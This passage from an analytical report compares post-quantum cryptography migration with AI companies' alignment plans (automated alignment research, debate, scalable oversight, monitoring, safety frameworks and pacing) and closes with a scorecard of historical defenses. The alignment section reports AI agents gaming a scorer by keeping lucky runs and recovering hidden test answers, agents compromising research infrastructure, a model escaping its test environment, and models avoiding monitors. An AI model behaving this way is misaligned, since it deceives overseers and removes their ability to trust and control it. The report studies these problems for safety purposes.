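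The new attack is much faster than earlier ones in theory but much slower in practice. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", which means it grows far more slowly than an exponential as the blocks in the equations get longer. For example, leaving out constants, an exponential running time could be 2^n and a quasi-polynomial one n^(log₂ n), where n is the block length. At n = 256, these are 2^256 and 2^64. Doubling n to 512 raises them to 2^512 and 2^81.

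At the sizes people use, the constants make the new attack impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The older attacks that Kyber's designers considered take around 2^151 ordinary operations. Longer blocks would favor the new attack, but the stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more blocks of the same length.

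Experts drew different lessons from this. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. Valsorda was reassured, because a leading AI company had evidently tried hard to break the standards and this was the best it could do. His point is fair, but any attack that uses the pattern undercuts the hope that the pattern is harmless. SIKE's collapse also shows that a scheme can fail with little warning.

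Anthropic's other three papers strengthened the case for lattice schemes without the pattern, though those schemes are slower and have larger keys. NIST has also chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

CIRG recommended continuing the migration, because a quantum computer that could run the new attack would have broken RSA and elliptic curves long before.

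### The NSA advisory and the undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later, on 2 December, NSA told the operators of US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The same day, US agencies announced that AI companies had made private disclosures. Many people assumed these concerned Anthropic's lattice papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that they did not. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the methods at risk.

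| Finding | Published? | Target | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack, July 2026 | Yes | A candidate signature scheme | Designers withdrew it |
| Simon's draft, July 2026 | Yes, and refuted in August | Lattice schemes | None |
| Anthropic's lattice attack, November 2026 | Yes | Lattice schemes with a repeating pattern | Slower in practice than older attacks |
| Private disclosures, announced December 2026 | No | Some cryptography in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Unknown |

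Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from NSA's instructions. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes NSA telling operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the 256-bit curves used across most of the web are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet move, which would make little sense if RSA were the problem.

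The inference is plausible but far from certain. NSA had never approved the flagged algorithms for national security systems under its current rules, so it might have written the same list without any new discovery. Garrett adds that NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each type, and leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the other public hints, which conflict. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, the most common US government curve, is "broken", though cryptographers also use that word for attacks that nobody could carry out. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are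 reading too much into the advisory.

If any of the hints are right, the threat to current public-key cryptography no longer depends only on quantum computers. An attack that runs on an ordinary computer would need no breakthrough in physics, and somebody may already know how to carry it out. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses had always existed. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them, a question nobody outside the agency can answer.

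The secrecy gives defenders time but makes it hard for them to set priorities. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade of the world's computer systems without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called for faster migration by organizations with sensitive data but "a measured approach" for most users. According to Soghoian, NIST said on 3 December that it would soon bring its timetable forward.

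### Why signatures lag behind key exchange

The new key exchange has spread quickly. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic on its network was protected by it. As with SHA-1 certificates, a few companies were responsible for most of the change. Browser makers and large hosting companies added ML-KEM in ordinary updates, so users didn't have to do anything. Traffic that doesn't involve a recent browser is often less well protected.

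At that time, the corresponding share for website signatures was zero, because no public certificate company was issuing quantum-resistant certificates that browsers would accept. The delay was partly deliberate. Most engineers worked on key exchange first because replacing signatures later doesn't expose old messages. The new signatures are also much larger than the ones they replace.

| Data sent | Elliptic curves | Quantum-resistant |
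|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, both directions | 64 bytes | 2,272 bytes (ML-KEM-768) |
| One signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes (ML-DSA-44) |
| One public key for checking signatures | 64 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Five signatures and two public keys | 448 bytes | 14,724 bytes |

The last row is typical of a visit to a secure website, because the browser has to check a chain of certificates and proofs that they appear in public logs. Sending almost 15 kilobytes before the page starts to load would noticeably slow some connections.

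Merkle Tree Certificates would avoid most of this. A certificate company would arrange a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes and sign only the top of the tree. Each website would send a short list of hashes to prove that its certificate belongs to the batch. For a million certificates, the list has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Valsorda considers this design far enough along for the web, but most other uses will have to make room for the larger signatures.

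Hardware will take longest. Many devices check their software against a public key that the manufacturer built into a chip, and nobody can change that key after the sale. Valsorda knew of no progress on replacing the keys inside the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors, and he no longer relies on those areas as a main line of defense. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, but that will not help with devices already in service.

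### Hybrids and swappable algorithms

Because a new scheme may fail, many systems use a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the older elliptic-curve method still protected any connections that attackers had recorded.

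Bernstein wants to keep hybrids. When the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the web's technical standards, asked in February 2026 for final objections to a specification for using ML-KEM alone, he objected on the cr.yp.to blog (2026). In a later post there, he writes that hybrids add little overhead and already protect most people, and he sees no good reason to give them up. Even if the mathematics holds, programmers can make mistakes in new software, and the repeating pattern is only one feature of ML-KEM that an attacker could try to exploit.

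Valsorda would drop hybrids for signatures. He agrees that hybrid key exchange was easy to add and made sense as a hedge. But a hybrid signature needs new formats for keys that people store and share for years, and a draft standard already listed 18 combinations. Supporting them would take time that engineers may not have, and the hybrid would help only if somebody broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer before quantum computers broke the old signatures.

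The two positions are compatible. Combining key-exchange algorithms adds little overhead, and key exchange protects secrets that an attacker can record in encrypted form, so a mistake there would be permanent. If ML-DSA failed, engineers would have to replace it in a hurry, but they could do so without exposing old messages.

The events of late 2026 complicate both arguments. The most common hybrid pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about the undisclosed weakness, anyone who knows it can break the elliptic curve, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the connection. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics. That would probably mean pairing ML-KEM with something like HQC, which would further increase the data each connection has to send.

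CIRG and NSA also recommend "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. For NSA, this includes spare memory and processing power, because a replacement may need more of both. Agility would have greatly shortened the long retirements of DES and MD5, and it lets a planner use ML-KEM now without relying on it entirely. But operators also have to switch the old algorithms off, or attackers may steer connections back to them.

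### Mosca's inequality with current dates

By Mosca's inequality, a plan protects all the data only if X ≤ Z − Y, where X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years migration takes, and Z is the number of years until the attack. The table shows the largest X that each of three plans allows, counting from December 2026 and assuming that each organization finishes at its deadline. The scenario in which a quantum computer capable of the attack arrives in 3 years matches the deadline that Google and Valsorda are working to.

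| Plan | Y | Machine in 3 years | Machine in 10 years | Machine in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, first half of 2027 | 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 9.5 years | 14.5 years |
| US agencies' most important systems, key exchange by 2030 | 4 years | Already late | 6 years | 11 years |
| US agencies' other systems, by 2035 | 9 years | Already late | 1 year | 6 years |

In every column, the replacement comes too late to protect a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 25 years, while a payment that matters for a week is safe in most columns. The limits are somewhat pessimistic because organizations usually move their most sensitive data first.

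Based on Mosca and Piani's survey of experts, an agency that finishes replacing its public-key cryptography in 2035 runs a risk of roughly one in three that a quantum computer able to break it will arrive first. The survey predates this year's lower estimates.

Signatures usually have an X of zero, so migration only has to finish before the attack. Keys built into hardware can take longer to replace. A car sold in 2027 with an elliptic-curve key in its chips may still be on the road in 2042, so Y for that car is 15 years unless the manufacturer replaces the chips.

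The score is *still open* overall, because no code-breaking quantum computer is known to exist and most digital signatures have not moved to quantum-resistant algorithms. The replacements were invented in time, provided that ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain secure. Web users with recent browsers have key exchange that should withstand a quantum computer. For anyone whose older traffic must stay secret after such a computer arrives, the defense is *late*, because no future migration can protect that traffic. If the undisclosed weaknesses allow practical attacks on elliptic curves, the attack date for much of the internet will have come before most organizations started to prepare.

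## Alignment plans that rely on future AI, 2022 to 2026

Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers already have replacement algorithms and mostly need people to install them. The companies building advanced AI are in a weaker position, because nobody has yet invented a reliable way to align systems much more capable than people. The companies plan to have AI systems do much of the work of inventing one.

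### How each generation helps align the next

The plan works roughly like this:

1. People align an AI system that is about as good at research as they are, while they can still check most of its work.
2. They set many copies of it to work on alignment research.
3. The copies develop ways to train and test a more capable successor. People check these methods, with help from other AI systems.
4. The developer trains the successor with the new methods and tests whether anyone can rely on it.
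5. The successor takes over the research, and the cycle repeats with people doing a smaller share of the work.

At each step of this plan, people only have to align a system slightly more capable than the ones they already trust. But the methods for each generation must be ready before the developer starts to depend on it, so each generation has its own deadline.

The attack date and the defense date are also closely linked, because an AI system that can do alignment research can probably also help build more capable AI.

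### Leike's proposal and the Superalignment team

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed this plan in 2022. He thought people might not be able to find a permanent solution to alignment by themselves. They could instead aim to build an AI system just capable and aligned enough to help with the rest of the work, similar to a startup's first rough product.

That December, Leike (2022) gave as one reason for optimism, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He repeated the point in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. A mathematician can usually check a proof in far less time than it took to find. If alignment research is similar, a few people could supervise a lot of AI labor.

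In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, which gave the plan a deadline of July 2027. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the goal as building a trustworthy, human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

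OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. This fixed the amount in 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more computers, even if the company had kept its promise. OpenAI never allocated the computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work cited by Fortune (2024).

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team, which had existed for ten months. Leike continued the same line of research at Anthropic. Like the vaccine programs, the team's plan for a future defense depended on an organization continuing to fund it.

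### The companies' current dates and triggers

OpenAI's plan now sets dates for building an automated researcher but not for solving alignment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on 6 September that the company had met the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

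OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but it writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Its Superalignment team had promised a solution to alignment by July 2027. OpenAI now promises an automated researcher eight months after that date, and this tool could speed up either capabilities or alignment research.

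Anthropic has set no date for automating alignment research. It says this automation becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep up. In his 2024 essay *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at the company, compared handing over this work to having the AI do its developers' homework. The handover would begin when models can do much of a researcher's work but are not yet dramatically better than people at most things.

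Google DeepMind published its plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, in April 2025. They consider it plausible that by 2030 AI will match highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Their main tool is "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help a person judge an answer as well as they could if they understood all the reasons behind it. They assume that capabilities will grow without sudden large jumps, so that tests on one generation of AI give some warning about the next.

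The forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls the decisive period "crunch time". It starts when AI has automated much of AI research and ends when AI becomes too powerful to control. In that period, companies would have an enormous supply of AI labor, which they could move from improving AI to aligning it and to defending against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

| Plan | Date or trigger | What is due |
|---|---|---|
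| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 | July 2027 | A solution to aligning superintelligent AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | September 2026 | A research intern (OpenAI says it met this) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
| Anthropic, 2024 essay | When models can do much of a researcher's work | AI systems do most alignment research |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No date, but very capable AI is plausible by 2030 | AI-assisted oversight that keeps up with capabilities |
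| Cotra's crunch time | When AI automates much of AI research | A large shift of AI labor to safety |

A plan with a trigger doesn't need a forecast, but somebody has to notice when the trigger occurs, and that may be hard. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present test results from METR, an independent evaluation group, and say that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

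There is a little evidence about whether companies will shift their labor to safety work. OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That was the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. But the plan requires companies to act before a failure, and OpenAI attributed the increase partly to the aftermath of a security incident in July.

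### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The Superalignment team's best-known result is a way to study the central problem before it arrives. People will one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Nobody can run that experiment yet, but researchers can have a small, weak model supervise a large, strong one. Collin Burns and colleagues did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023):

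1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. It became the teacher, and it still made many mistakes.
2. The teacher answered a new set of questions.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, mistakes included.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done with perfect supervision.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the teacher scores W, the student S and the perfectly supervised copy C, then

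PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the perfectly supervised copy 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that just copies its teacher scores 0. A student can do better because it already learned a lot about the task in earlier training, and the teacher's labels mostly show it which of its abilities to use.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the labels. It usually recovered less than 20% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This was discouraging because companies use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

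### Anthropic's automated researchers

In 2026 a team at Anthropic that included Leike gave this problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both small enough to retrain in under two hours. Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR on chatbot preferences was 0.23.

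Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on it for five days, each on its own isolated computer. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and posted what they learned to a shared forum, and a separate server scored their predictions. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

Most of the methods they found were simple, but Wen and colleagues described a few as "alien". One of these used the strong model's representations of the training examples to check whether similar examples had received the same label from the teacher. It discarded the half that fitted worst and trained on the rest, reaching a PGR of 0.75.

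When all nine agents started from the same instructions, they soon converged on a few approaches. Giving each one a different starting direction led to faster progress and a better final score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps made them perform worse, because it kept them from running a small test before committing to a large one.

The comparison with people somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They used this to keep lucky runs and to recover some of the hidden test answers by watching how the score changed. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and blocking one led the agents to another.

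Trying the methods on other tasks and models is a better test. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chatbot preferences and tried them on mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. They may be right, but the experiment has not yet produced a usable improvement at production scale.

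Anthropic got further in an August 2026 follow-up, in which agents trained models to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The improved model also behaved more safely in longer conversations with an automated auditing tool. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 brought a version of a larger model almost to the alignment score of the commercial release.

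In both experiments, a computer could score the result. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for problems of this kind, and that the hard part now is designing tests that agents can't game. Nobody has a way to score whether a model would behave well in a situation unlike any in its tests.

### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's figures cover ordinary research at the company, most of which isn't about alignment. OpenAI published its latest figures in November 2026, estimating how often agents finished a researcher's task without any help:

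| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. If researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the rise could understate that improvement.

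By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the August figure. In mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still chose the research priorities, and over the preceding six months more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks had needed at least one human correction.

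Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise. Neither company's estimate shows how well AI does at alignment research in particular.

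### Debate

If AI systems do most of the research, people need a way to judge it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either.

Suppose one debater says a 300-page contract has no penalty for late delivery. The judge has no time to read it all, so the other debater points to a sentence on page 212, and the judge reads that page. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the argument narrows until the judge can settle it by checking something small. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only short checks could in theory decide any question a computer could answer using a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. Most computer scientists believe this includes far more questions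 than the judge could settle by reading a single written proof.

Early results were good, even though real debaters are imperfect. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of task, with weaker models as judges. Debate always worked better than having one AI argue to the judge for an assigned answer. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Results were mixed when the debaters were only better at the task, which would mostly be the situation with superhuman AI.

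There is also a known way for a dishonest debater to win. It can split a false argument into hundreds of plausible steps, one of which is wrong, so that even an honest and equally capable opponent can't find the mistake. The prover-estimator version of debate, published in 2025, tries to fix this:

1. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true.
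3. The prover picks an estimate that it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without finding the exact error. The method comes with a proof that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and only some real arguments will meet that condition.

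### Oversight across a capability gap

The plan depends on each generation of AI supervising a stronger one, so it matters how fast supervision weakens as the capability gap grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated the players with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the weaker player should win about one game in eleven.

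They then calculated how well a chain would do, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one that goes on to check the next. Small steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Five checks that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues looked for the best number of steps in each game. For a total gap of 400 points, the chance of success was:

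| Game | What the overseer must do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is lying about its role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Oversee a stronger model in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

Larger gaps made the results worse. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and a developer can use several kinds of check at once. A system that misbehaves repeatedly is also more likely to be caught. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, the overseer would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. But these are poor odds for an overseer when the system needs to succeed only once, and finding hidden flaws in code is close to what people would need from an AI that checks another AI's research.

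### Monitoring as a stopgap

While alignment remains unsolved, developers rely on monitoring. Typically, one AI system reads another's actions and written reasoning and blocks anything dangerous. How well this works depends on "monitorability", which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI tests leading models before release.

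In May 2026 the institute warned that monitorability was likely to decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. Newer models are also better at avoiding monitors in tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

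Triple DES was slow and awkward, but it stayed roughly as strong as ever while cryptographers prepared AES. Monitoring, by contrast, gets weaker as the monitored systems get more capable, so a developer who counts on it to work for ten years may get much less time.

### Safety frameworks and their triggers

Since 2023 the leading companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs once tests show it has a dangerous capability. Under these frameworks, a company keeps developing AI and counts on having the safeguards ready when the capability appears.

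So far the companies have been best prepared for misuse of biological and chemical knowledge. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The protections included programs that block dangerous conversations and tighter security for the model itself. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with its ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind did so in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All three companies acted before they had proof that their models could give this kind of help.

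They were less ready for models that act on their own. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments, after discovering that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions. On 7 August it found early evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, and moved work on the model into more secure environments.

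| Trigger | Date | Safeguard at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 might help make weapons | May 2025 | Ready, under a security standard narrowed days earlier |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent might help make biological weapons | July 2025 | Ready |
| Google DeepMind: early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Ready |
| OpenAI: agents compromise research infrastructure | July 2026 | Not ready, and added afterward |
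| OpenAI: Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | August 2026 | Partly ready, with new restrictions |

The companies have also changed their rules as their models approached the thresholds. Days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats from employees with privileged access. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

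The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't have adequate safeguards in place. The new policy substituted published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. That is a reasonable point, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when it made the commitment. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a commitment that the company can rewrite when it is close to taking effect. The new policy may still prove more useful than a promise the company would not have kept, since regular reports at least let outsiders see what it is doing.

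### Buying time in 2026

If a defense is going to be late, a planner can try to delay the attack, as AI companies began doing in the summer of 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, and to the latest models that OpenAI meant to release.

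OpenAI's own data show that such a restriction may do little to slow a company down. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analyzed. Researchers moved other work onto the idle machines, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That made up about 85% of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction slowed work on the model that worried OpenAI, as intended, but research on other models sped up.

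In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. His appeal came out on the same holiday weekend as the announcement that the research intern was ready (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Two weeks later OpenAI paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause it also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

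OpenAI used the time to add safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI would like this documentation to become as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, but calls that an aspiration for now. These measures contain a model that misbehaves, but they don't align it.

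Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018, has suggested a more regular delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one.

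Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wording allows it to use the model for alignment research immediately, which would give safety researchers a small head start. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported that the company was delaying its next training run. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January.

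Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much the waits would delay superintelligence, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait after each new frontier model would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", whereas the legal minimum would gain about a third of a year by this estimate. The model rests on many uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but OpenAI's experience in August supports the estimate, since work there also shifted to whatever remained available.

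In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei's essay but doubted that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

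It is not yet known whether automated alignment research will work. AI agents can already improve scores on well-defined alignment problems, but there is no method for aligning systems far more capable than people. The July 2027 deadline has not passed, but the team that set it no longer exists.

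## What the cases show when scored together

Nobody can score the alignment plans yet, but most of the older bets have had a result. The table lists 19 of them. When a bet turned out differently for different users, the table gives it one overall score. DES, for example, counts as partly in time because only some organizations had moved to Triple DES before 1998.

| Case | Year of bet | Forecast | Attack date | Defense date | Main cause of delay | Score |
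|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES's 56-bit key | 1977 | Regular reviews would catch the danger | 1998 or earlier | Mid-1990s for some, after 1998 for others | Deployment | Partly in time |
| RSA key lengths | 1977 | Longer keys would stay ahead of factoring | 2026 for 1024 bits | About 2014 for websites | Deployment | Partly in time |
| MD5 | 1996 | Users could switch before a full attack | 2004 to 2008 | After 2008 | Deployment | Late |
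| SHA-1 on the web | 2005 | Browsers would drop it before an attack | February 2017 | January 2017 | None | In time |
| SHA-3 as a backup | 2007 | Ready if SHA-2 fails | None yet | None yet | – | Still open |
| Virus signatures | 1980s | A cure before each virus spread far | Each new virus | Days later, for those who updated | Deployment | Partly in time |
| IBM's immune system | 1994 | In IBM's product by about 1996 | March 1999 | After October 2000 | Development | Late |
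| Patches against worms | By 2001 | Users would patch before an attack | July 2001 | About 2005 | Deployment | Late |
| AI defenders of software | 2016 | Flaws fixed before attackers use them | Unclear | None yet | Deployment | Still open |
| HIV vaccine | 1984 | Ready for testing in about two years | Before 1984 | None | Invention | Never arrived |
| Project BioShield | 2004 | New anthrax vaccine within two years | 2001 for anthrax | 2023 for an improved anthrax vaccine | Development | Partly in time |
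| COVID-19 vaccines | 2017 | A fast vaccine for an unknown disease | Early 2020 | 2021 in rich countries | Development and supply | Partly in time |
| 100 Days Mission | 2021 | A vaccine within 100 days | None yet | None yet | Funding | Still open |
| Spam | 2004 | Solved by January 2006 | Before 2004 | By 2015 for large webmail services | Deployment | Partly in time |
| Olympic retesting | 2004 | Better tests within eight years | Each Games | Mostly 2016 or later | Invention | Partly in time |
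| Deepfake detection | 2016 | Software would expose forgeries | By early 2024 | None | Invention | Never arrived |
| AI text detection | 2023 | Teachers could identify AI essays | Late 2022 | None | Invention | Never arrived |
| Provenance records | 2021 | Genuine images would carry proof | By early 2024 | None | Deployment | Never arrived |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography | 2016 | Migration finished by 2035 | Unknown | Under way | Deployment | Still open |

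### How often the defense came in time

Four of the bets are still open. Of the other 15, one was in time, seven were partly in time, three were late and four never produced a working defense. The one full success is the web's move away from SHA-1, which was in time only against attackers the public knows about.

Laplace's rule turns such a count into a rough forecast for the next case. It estimates the chance of success as (successes + 1)/(cases + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This keeps a short run of results from producing an estimate of 0 or 100%. If only "in time" counts as success, the estimate is

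(1 + 1)/(15 + 2) ≈ 12%.

Counting "partly in time" as a success gives eight successes and raises the estimate to 9/17, or 53%. Which figure is more useful depends on the harm. COVID-19 vaccines came late for many people but saved millions of others, so it would be odd to call them a failure. But if a single release of mirror bacteria could be irreversible, a defense that protected only some people would offer little reassurance.

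Other choices matter less, though they still move the numbers:

| Way of counting | Cases | Only "in time" succeeds | "Partly in time" succeeds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled cases only | 15 | 12% | 53% |
| Open cases included as failures | 19 | 10% | 43% |
| Open cases included as successes | 19 | 29% | 62% |
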